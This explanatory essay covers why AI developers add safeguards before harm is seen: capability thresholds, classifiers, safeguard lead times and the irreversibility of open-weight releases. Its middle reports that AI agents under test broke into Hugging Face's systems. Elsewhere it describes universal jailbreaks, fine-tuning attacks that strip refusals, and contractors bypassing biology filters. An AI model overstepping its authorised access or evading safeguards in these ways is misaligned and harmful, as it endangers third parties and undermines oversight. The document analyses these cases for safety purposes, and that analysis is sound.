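# Why AI Developers Impose Safeguards Before Any Harm Is Observed

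## What does it mean to impose a safeguard before harm is observed?

Companies that build advanced AI systems now often restrict a model before anyone has used it, or one like it, to do serious damage. Since 2025 the leading developers have put costly protections on new models, mostly against biological weapons and large-scale hacking. They did this without any recorded catastrophe, and often without proof that the model in question was dangerous. In one of the latest cases, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

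The protections apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer produces by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Most frontier models are hosted, meaning users send requests to the developer's servers and have no access to the weights. This lets the developer monitor use, change the model or withdraw it. The developer gives up that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights.

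A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Deployment safeguards limit misuse by people with access to it. A common one is the classifier, a separate model that checks the conversation for signs of danger. On the web page that accompanies its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers that score an answer while the main model is still writing it, so the system can step in before the answer is finished. Security safeguards prevent theft of the weights. Under the plans on the same page, no employee keeps permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. Someone who needs them must give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and the access is temporary. Classifiers depend on this security because they run on the developer's servers, and a thief with the weights would run the model without them.

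### The if-then rule

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs by using a safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the protections it must have. In its basic form, the framework requires the developer to test the model and compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place before releasing it. This requirement depends only on the model's ability, so it applies even if nobody has been hurt.

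Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix a failed laboratory process. The company tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release.

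A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the scores along with any other evidence. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The same group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee. So the rule is less mechanical than "if-then" suggests, because it depends on the judgement of people who work for the company that wants to release the model.

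OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI judges this by uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools available in 2021. A High model needs strong security during development and strong safeguards against misuse before release. A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could, once connected to laboratory equipment, produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for that level, and its rule is to halt further development until it has.

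The lower threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is close to OpenAI's. It covers models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The upper threshold covers models that could replace the leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop and deploy a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

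Both companies revise these documents. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and its if-then rule is looser than the one it replaced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

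The change makes little practical difference at the lower biological threshold, because Anthropic has committed to keeping or improving its existing protections. At the upper threshold, there is a gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself. It recommends that the industry make its models hard to misuse or steal, even for well-resourced attackers. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on early detection.

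OpenAI's current version is the second, dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly date back to 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI was still judging a new model by the existing thresholds. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI too may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

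### Four grounds for acting

A developer that applies safeguards may have better or worse grounds for doing so. They run from strongest to weakest as follows:

1. Harm has occurred. Someone has used a model to do damage, or a model has done it without being asked.
2. Tests have demonstrated the dangerous capability, though no one has yet come to harm through it.
3. The developer cannot rule out the capability. The results are too high for comfort and too uncertain for a verdict. To apply the safeguards for a threshold on this ground is precautionary activation.
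4. The developer forecasts the capability for a coming model.

Hardly anyone objects to acting after harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. The developers' distinctive position concerns the other three grounds.

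One OpenAI model, Astra, moved from the third ground to the second in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them with no human involved. OpenAI immediately tightened security around Astra and paused internal work with it that did not meet the new standard.

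By 1 September, OpenAI had judged that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model discovered unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, the model would have spent the preceding weeks under the older, weaker controls. The suspicion proved correct in this case, but tests of a harmless model can also be inconclusive, and the developer has then taken on the burden of protection that nobody needed.

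Ruling out a capability is also getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that such determinations required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

A forecast is the weakest ground for imposing a safeguard, and developers use it mainly to start preparing. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reports that the company's models improved from 27% in August to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. OpenAI began to plan as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. Under its framework, work on safeguards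 begins once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

In each of these cases, there was evidence before any harm was observed. A test score, a working attack on a browser or a steep trend is evidence about what a model can do. For harm to occur, somebody must also want to do the damage, get past the safeguards, obtain materials and succeed in the physical work, and testing a model provides little information about most of these conditions. The dispute is therefore over how far a developer may infer harm from a model's abilities.

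The absence of AI disasters before April 2025 is also weak evidence that stronger models are safe. When OpenAI published its framework that month, its tests indicated that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were too weak to pose severe biological or cyber risks.

OpenAI selects risks partly because they lack a precedent. It reserves its closest tracking for harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Net new means that nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools that existed before frontier AI. This definition all but excludes harms that have a precedent, and OpenAI accepts in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

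In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the probability of harm from AI is not fixed, because whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and on how developers test them. If that is right, a year without observed harm after a developer adds safeguards is hard to interpret, since the safeguards may have worked or there may have been no harm to prevent.

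### OpenAI's statement of June 2025

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) states the position plainly. OpenAI expected its coming models to reach the High threshold, and called it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and cannot definitively predict real-world misuse. It also acknowledged that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

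The assumptions are hard to test because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed. They have to give novices harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and they can disagree about how close the resemblance is. OpenAI was investing in laboratory studies of this kind, but it put safeguards in place without waiting for the results. An early version of the safeguards was already running on models such as o3, which OpenAI placed below the High threshold. Monitoring systems blocked suspicious answers and passed some cases to human reviewers, and OpenAI could suspend accounts. It also trained its models to give the general public only high-level answers on sensitive biology, without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI said that using these safeguards on less dangerous models helped it improve the technical systems and fix problems in the human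 review.

A month later, in July 2025, OpenAI first applied the principle to a product when it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and activated the matching safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May.

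In June 2025, OpenAI said it would not wait for an attack before imposing safeguards, but it offered little beyond an appeal to the stakes to explain how much evidence short of an attack is enough. If the imagined harm is large enough, such an appeal could justify almost any restriction on the basis of almost any inconclusive test. Advocates of permissionless innovation, who hold that new technology should be allowed by default and that those who would restrict it bear the burden of proof, have good reason to press this objection.

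The case for acting early therefore rests on four reasons besides the size of the harm. First, safeguards have a lead time, because they take time to build and make reliable, so a developer that starts only when the danger is plain may finish too late. Second, once someone has released or stolen a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Third, capabilities can jump between one model and the next, so the fact that one model was harmless is weak evidence that the next will be. Fourth, evidence of risk arrives more slowly than new models do, so developers must choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The International AI Safety Report calls this choice the evidence dilemma.

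## How long does it take to build a safeguard?

The lead-time argument starts from the facts that safeguards take time to build and that nobody knows in advance which model will cross a capability threshold. A developer that could build a safeguard overnight would lose very little by waiting for proof that a model was dangerous. But if a safeguard takes L months to build and make reliable, the developer has to start once the chance of a crossing within the next L months is high enough, which may be well before any model has crossed.

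Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, the developer releases a new model every three months, and each model has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold that requires the safeguard if no earlier model has. Two models will come out during those six months. The chance that neither crosses the threshold is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so a developer that starts building today still has a 36% chance of a crossing before the safeguard is ready. A developer that starts only when a model crosses the threshold must either hold that model back for six months or run it unprotected for that long.

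Starting today shortens the expected gap but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the next two models are due in one month and in four months. The first has a 20% chance of crossing, which would leave five months without the safeguard. The chance that the second is the first to cross is 16%, which would leave two months. The average gap is 0.2 × 5 + 0.16 × 2, or about 1.3 months, compared with six months for the developer that waits.

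A safeguard started early may sit unused. At a 20% chance per model, the first crossing comes on average with the fifth model, thirteen months from now, about eight months after the safeguard is finished. So "high enough" depends on how bad a month of exposure or delay is compared with a month of running a safeguard before it is needed. The arithmetic doesn't include that comparison, and it takes L as given, though the record suggests that L is hard to estimate.

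### The protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's case is the best documented. In 2025 the company sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The baseline, ASL-2, consisted mainly of training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and theft by most attackers other than states that target the company directly. Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached the lower biological threshold.

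Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 in February 2025 because the model was far enough below that threshold. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the model did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and that the general pace of progress suggested that a model would cross the threshold soon. After the launch, the company decided to give its next top model the ASL-3 protections even if nobody had yet shown that the model needed them. It wanted to be able to apply the protections before they might be required, and to get started on the repeated revisions it expected to make.

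The design was based on how an attacker would use the model. Specialists whom Anthropic consulted, from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, described weapon-making as long, skilled work that is prone to failure. An amateur would therefore have to return to the model many times, and a single leaked fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin, would matter little. The main worry was the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions.

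To build its classifiers, Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that divided uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that might be legitimate but related to weapons, and those that were plainly harmless. It used these rules to generate artificial requests and answers, then trained language models on them to block harmful ones. The classifiers checked both requests and answers, and at launch they covered only biological weapons.

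Several slower measures backed them up. Monitoring software reviewed conversations afterwards, when it no longer had to work in real time. A bug bounty paid outside hackers to find universal jailbreaks, and specialist firms watched forums and black markets for any in circulation. Anthropic planned to respond to each jailbreak within days or weeks by generating many variants of it and training a classifier to block them. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

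Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including a list of approved software for staff computers and limits on outbound data. By then 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had anticipated in its own standard.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these protections in May 2025 without knowing whether the model needed them. It explained in its announcement that its rules required the higher standard both for models that had reached a threshold and for models it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2.

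One experiment shows why Opus 4 was harder to classify. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, while people who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave this as an uplift of 2.53 times, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 and a threshold of 2.8. A score of 70%, which is within the margin of error, would have reached the threshold. However, every participant made critical errors.

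A larger trial would have narrowed the margin, but it would not have answered the main question of what such a score means for a real attacker over several months. Anthropic did not know how skilled that attacker would be, and experts disagreed about how much depends on practical knowledge that people don't pick up from text. Some outside testers had also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic found that a model takes longer to assess the closer it is to a threshold, so waiting for a verdict would have delayed Opus 4's release for an unknown time.

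Anthropic said that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later it still could not tell whether the model was, and it was requiring ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general ability. If a developer can lift a precaution only by proving a model harmless, and it has no way to prove that, the precaution is likely to become permanent.

By June 2026, Anthropic was treating its newest model, Mythos 5, as having the capability in question. In August, it stated that its assessments showed Fable 5, the version for general release, could give significant uplift to a malicious actor. If the 2025 protections were early, they were early by about a year, close to the idle time in the invented case.

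### From the plan to a working safeguard

Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, when its teams were already building them. Much like the final version, the plans included classifiers, slower monitoring behind them and controlled exemptions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. A revised version did much better on both counts. Anthropic then invited outside hackers to attack classifiers it had not yet released, using Sonnet 3.7 as the underlying model (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

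Seven months passed between the published plan and the activation, and the work had started even earlier. Anthropic decided about three months before the next model's release to apply the protections to it. If it had started the engineering then, it would have had less than half as much time.

Seven months is only a rough measure, though, because nobody was attacking and a company in an emergency might work faster. But much of the time seems to have gone on coordination, which is hard to rush. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the safety policy inside Anthropic and later led its rewriting, describes what a classifier needs besides research. Engineers have to fit it into the production systems and keep it cheap to run. Other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks, rule on requests for exemptions, and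 make sure the partners who offer Claude on their own platforms run the same filters. Many of these people have other work and their own ideas about what is dangerous. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks.

When time runs short, a developer can also lower the standard. On 14 May 2025, the month of the activation, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the revision minor. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access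 to the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have.

Even after the safeguards were switched on, they did not work everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on a later risk report. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them had no screening that could stop a would-be attacker.

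Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its risk estimate for that period from very low to low. It also said other gaps of this kind had become more likely. If lead time runs until a safeguard works reliably, Anthropic's was at least eighteen months, from the published plan to the closing of this gap.

A crude safeguard takes much less time to build. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters passed almost all questions about biology to a weaker model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that it would catch some legitimate scientific work.

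Two months later, a more precise classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that holding the model back until the filter was much better would have delayed it by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. A developer without a finished safeguard can therefore block far too much at first and refine the filter later, instead of delaying the model or releasing it unprotected. This weakens the lead-time argument a little, since the invented case allowed only the last two choices. The argument still applies, because in June 2026 Anthropic could put up a broad filter quickly with methods it had been developing since at least 2024.

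### What use taught the developers

Anthropic's second reason for starting early was that it expected to have to revise the protections, and its later account largely supports this. In 2025 the company presented after-the-fact monitoring as an important backstop, but by February 2026 it had given monitoring lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". Exemptions at first covered whole organisations, but from November 2025 large organisations could get them only for individual employees who demonstrably needed them. The company also changed the classifiers repeatedly, and generally ran a separate bug bounty before each major change.

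In an average month, more than 100 hackers took part in the bounty, which paid up to $45,000 per universal jailbreak. Anthropic learned of several jailbreaks from them and other testers, most of which seemed to make the model's answers worse. It knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation, but the ones it found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. Its 2025 case for the safeguards had relied on quick repairs, and a company can hardly find out how fast it makes repairs until people are breaking its safeguards.

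The classifiers improved with further development. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that checks traffic in two stages. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it increased computing by 3.5% and would have refused 0.05% of requests. A developer that started building classifiers only when a model was plainly dangerous would have had to protect that model with something closer to the first prototype.

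OpenAI got similar practice by running early biology safeguards on o3 and other models below the High threshold. It released ChatGPT Agent a month after describing that trial. A developer that had waited until that release to set up its review teams would have had no time to practise.

Testing the safeguards also required an unusual mix of skills. Most people who are good at breaking safeguards can't tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience breaking models. OpenAI worked with both groups and paired them for the most sophisticated tests. Such teams take time to assemble, even when the danger is urgent.

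OpenAI gave no figures for false alarms, missed cases or the speed of review, so readers have only the company's word for how large the benefit was. The trial also used a weaker model, which can't give the most dangerous answers, so it could not test how well the monitors would catch them.

In April 2026 Anthropic took the same approach to hacking. It kept its strongest model, Mythos Preview, on limited release and first put its new cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7, a model whose hacking ability it had tried to limit during training. Anthropic said that what it learned from real use would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models. Fable 5, the first of these, came out less than two months later.

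### Guessing the threat wrong

A developer that builds a safeguard before any harm has occurred has to guess how an attacker will behave, and the guess may be wrong. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 classifiers on the assumption that an amateur needs help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, but it admits that it can't be confident of this. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, which would make a brief jailbreak much more dangerous than Anthropic assumed. The classifiers would still block many such requests, but Anthropic is less confident in them for that scenario.

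The original threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but by February 2026 Anthropic had narrowed its analysis to chemical and biological ones. Anthropic reasoned that knowledge speeds up the production of these far more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the main obstacle is access to materials. It gave priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic.

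Security offers a clearer example of a poor fit. ASL-3 led Anthropic to concentrate on theft of the weights, and Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from the many small, dull improvements that protect a company against many kinds of attack. In the spring of 2026, The Next Web reports, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without the blocking biology classifiers. They took no weights, and the flaw was an ordinary one in access management, the kind of weakness Karnofsky had in mind.

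Anthropic has found something similar among people who misuse its models for hacking. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, identifies a greater danger in the use of AI throughout an intrusion than in the large-scale development of new attacks, which many commentators focus on. AI lets attackers work through the steps of an intrusion faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A filter that looked only for new exploits would miss much of this.

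The guess about biological weapons may still have been right, but the same effort might have prevented more harm elsewhere. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether strong protection on this narrow set of topics deserved all the energy it got, and asks whether moderate protection on a wider set would have been better. His doubt carries some weight because he worked on the safeguards and still favours policies of this kind.

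The objection grows stronger the further ahead a developer tries to build. Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it could not say what protections models that advanced would need. Staff understood the next level to mean roughly security against state-backed attackers, and the company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security so quickly without pausing development or doing something close to it.

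By the lead-time argument, this was a reason to start at once, but Karnofsky writes that the urgency behind the ASL-3 work disappeared. The goal was so daunting and abstract that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope. They were also under pressure to find that models had not crossed the threshold, because crossing it would have obliged the company to stop. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic judged unreasonably as a result, but he concludes that people work best towards a target that is both ambitious and achievable. Starting early therefore helps if engineers know roughly what they are building.

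### Work that carries over

A wrong guess wastes less work when the developer can reuse more of what it built, and much of the classifier method can be reused. To cover a new danger, a developer can rewrite the classifier's constitution, which is a written set of rules, then generate new examples and train again. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the original paper's claim that this lets developers adapt rapidly to new threats. Anthropic has since used similar classifiers against hacking. For the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter, it rewrote the constitution, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier in several weeks, compared with at least seven months for the first version.

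Access controls built for one threat also work against others. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights works against any thief, whatever the motive. Customer vetting procedures, the bug bounty and the links between the research, product and sales teams are also useful against threats that the company didn't have in mind when it set up these measures.

The parts of a safeguard most likely to be wasted are those that depend on specific assumptions about the attacker, such as the exact line between permitted and forbidden biology and the eight harmful questions that hackers in the bug bounty try to get answered. Preparations for a level that the developer hasn't defined are riskier still, since they may produce nothing usable. Even general tools can turn out less useful than expected, as the after-the-fact monitoring did.

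A developer therefore needs a long time to build the general machinery and a shorter time to fit it to a specific danger. It has good reason to start on the machinery while the chance of a crossing is still low, because little of that work will be wasted if the threat turns out differently. The fitting can wait until the danger is clearer. In the invented case, a developer that already had the machinery and needed only two more months would see at most one new model during those months, and its chance of being caught unready would fall from 36% to 20% or less.

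## What cannot be undone once model weights are released or stolen?

A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistake after release, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5's crude biology filter two months after launch, or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to the old version because outside testers found that the new one flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that later drew more than three million downloads a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

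A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, but people with their own copies can keep using the old version. Websites that distribute models can delete the files, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A motivated person can still find a copy that somebody else has kept.

Withdrawing a hosted model stops further use, but it doesn't undo harm already done or delete answers that users have saved, so it helps only if the developer notices the danger in time.

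Classifiers, monitoring and account suspensions also don't apply to a copy, because they all work outside the model. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, mainly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals depend on the same weights as the model's knowledge, but further training can weaken them and leave most of the knowledge intact. Further training also costs very little compared with the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

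A model can even lose its safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that further training on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's refusals. They add that one person who strips the safeguards on purpose can pass the altered copy to many others. However, they expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain.

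Employees of Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, helped write that framework. They still accept that developers should set more cautious thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because no later layer of protection can make up for a bad release. Anthropic came close to ruling out open release for models that need its ASL-3 protections. Its 2025 standard required tests showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic conceded in a footnote that such tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the weights were public.

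### When waiting is worth the cost

Economists worked out the logic of irreversible choices in the 1970s by studying land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Development is permanent, while preserving the area leaves the planner free to develop it later. Keeping that choice is valuable if the planner expects to learn more, and this value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, counts against developing now. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take the irreversible step too often.

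The same reasoning applies to model weights. Suppose a model yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods but has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it causes harm of 300 in the second period unless the developer withdraws it first. The developer will know whether it is dangerous by the end of the first period.

| Choice | If the model is safe (95%) | If it is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
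|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | 20 | −280 | 5 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if dangerous | 20 | 10 | 19.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 10 | −290 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the weights now looks acceptable on its own, since the benefits of 20 exceed the expected harm of 15. But waiting is worth almost twice as much, even though the developer gives up all the first-period benefits. Hosting is better still, because the developer gets those benefits while it learns.

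If the probability of danger is p, releasing now is worth 20 − 300p on average and waiting is worth 10(1 − p). Waiting is therefore the better choice only when p is above 10/290, or about 3.4%. At a risk of 1%, releasing now is worth 17 and waiting is worth 9.9.

Waiting also helps only if the developer learns something during the first period. If it learns nothing, it can then release the weights, which is worth −5, or never release them, which is worth 0. Both are worse than releasing them at the start, which is worth 5.

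In practice, waiting may not reveal that a model is dangerous. Suppose that it would expose a dangerous model with probability q, and that the developer releases the model if it finds nothing wrong. Waiting is then worth 14.5q − 5, which is more than 5 only if q is above about 69%. So the permanence of an open release isn't enough to justify delaying it. The developer also needs a fairly reliable way to find out, during the delay, whether the model is dangerous. If the developer can withdraw the model after release, it has no reason to delay in this example.

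The figures are invented, and no developer can measure the real ones precisely. But a developer might still host a model first and open it later because, as Tse and colleagues observe, it can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again.

### Ways to learn before an open release

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in stages in 2019. The company worried that people would use it to produce harmful material such as fake news and spam. In February it published only the smallest version, which had about a twelfth as many weights as the largest. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

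Each of these releases was irreversible, but the smaller models gave OpenAI and outside researchers a chance to look for misuse before the next one. The delay lasted nine months, and the feared harm did not appear. That is weak evidence about whether the caution was sensible, since OpenAI could not have known the result beforehand. It is better evidence that a delay may achieve little when others can do the same work. In August 2019, two graduate students published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding.

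Developers now have more ways to open a model gradually. Casper and colleagues describe trials with small groups of users, and services that let outsiders retrain a model while it stays on the developer's servers. A developer could use such a service to see how people alter the model before releasing the weights. It would then want to allow even training data that looks harmful, because a strict filter would hide the misuse the developer was trying to discover.

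Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI modified the model as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled adversary with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

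Retraining gpt-oss almost eliminated its refusals, with little effect on its general ability. In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests, but fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the High threshold in both fields.

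OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High, even after the retraining. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what the public could already get from other open models. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

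The test let the developer learn without waiting for anyone to misuse the model. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

The result is less certain than a pass suggests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Their biology tests were again mostly harmless stand-ins. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

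The first of these weaknesses gets worse over time as attackers' methods improve. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test and tighten the safeguards, but the August 2025 assessment of gpt-oss has to remain correct for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model.

### Can safeguards survive tampering?

An open release would be less risky if developers could build safeguards that further training did not remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and they usually measure durability by how many training steps, or small adjustments of the weights, it takes to undo the safeguard. Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps or more. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers can typically undo such defences within dozens of steps, and the best last for several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost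 tens of dollars.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Other researchers had hardened five of the models. The team counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including the five hardened ones, was vulnerable to at least one attack.

These were mostly small models, and the test measured whether they would comply with harmful requests. A small model that no longer refuses may still be unable to give much dangerous help. The finding therefore matters most for models that have reached a capability threshold, because without refusals they could give an attacker real help.

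Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, which for a time looked like the most promising defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained without texts on biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than models with defences added after training.

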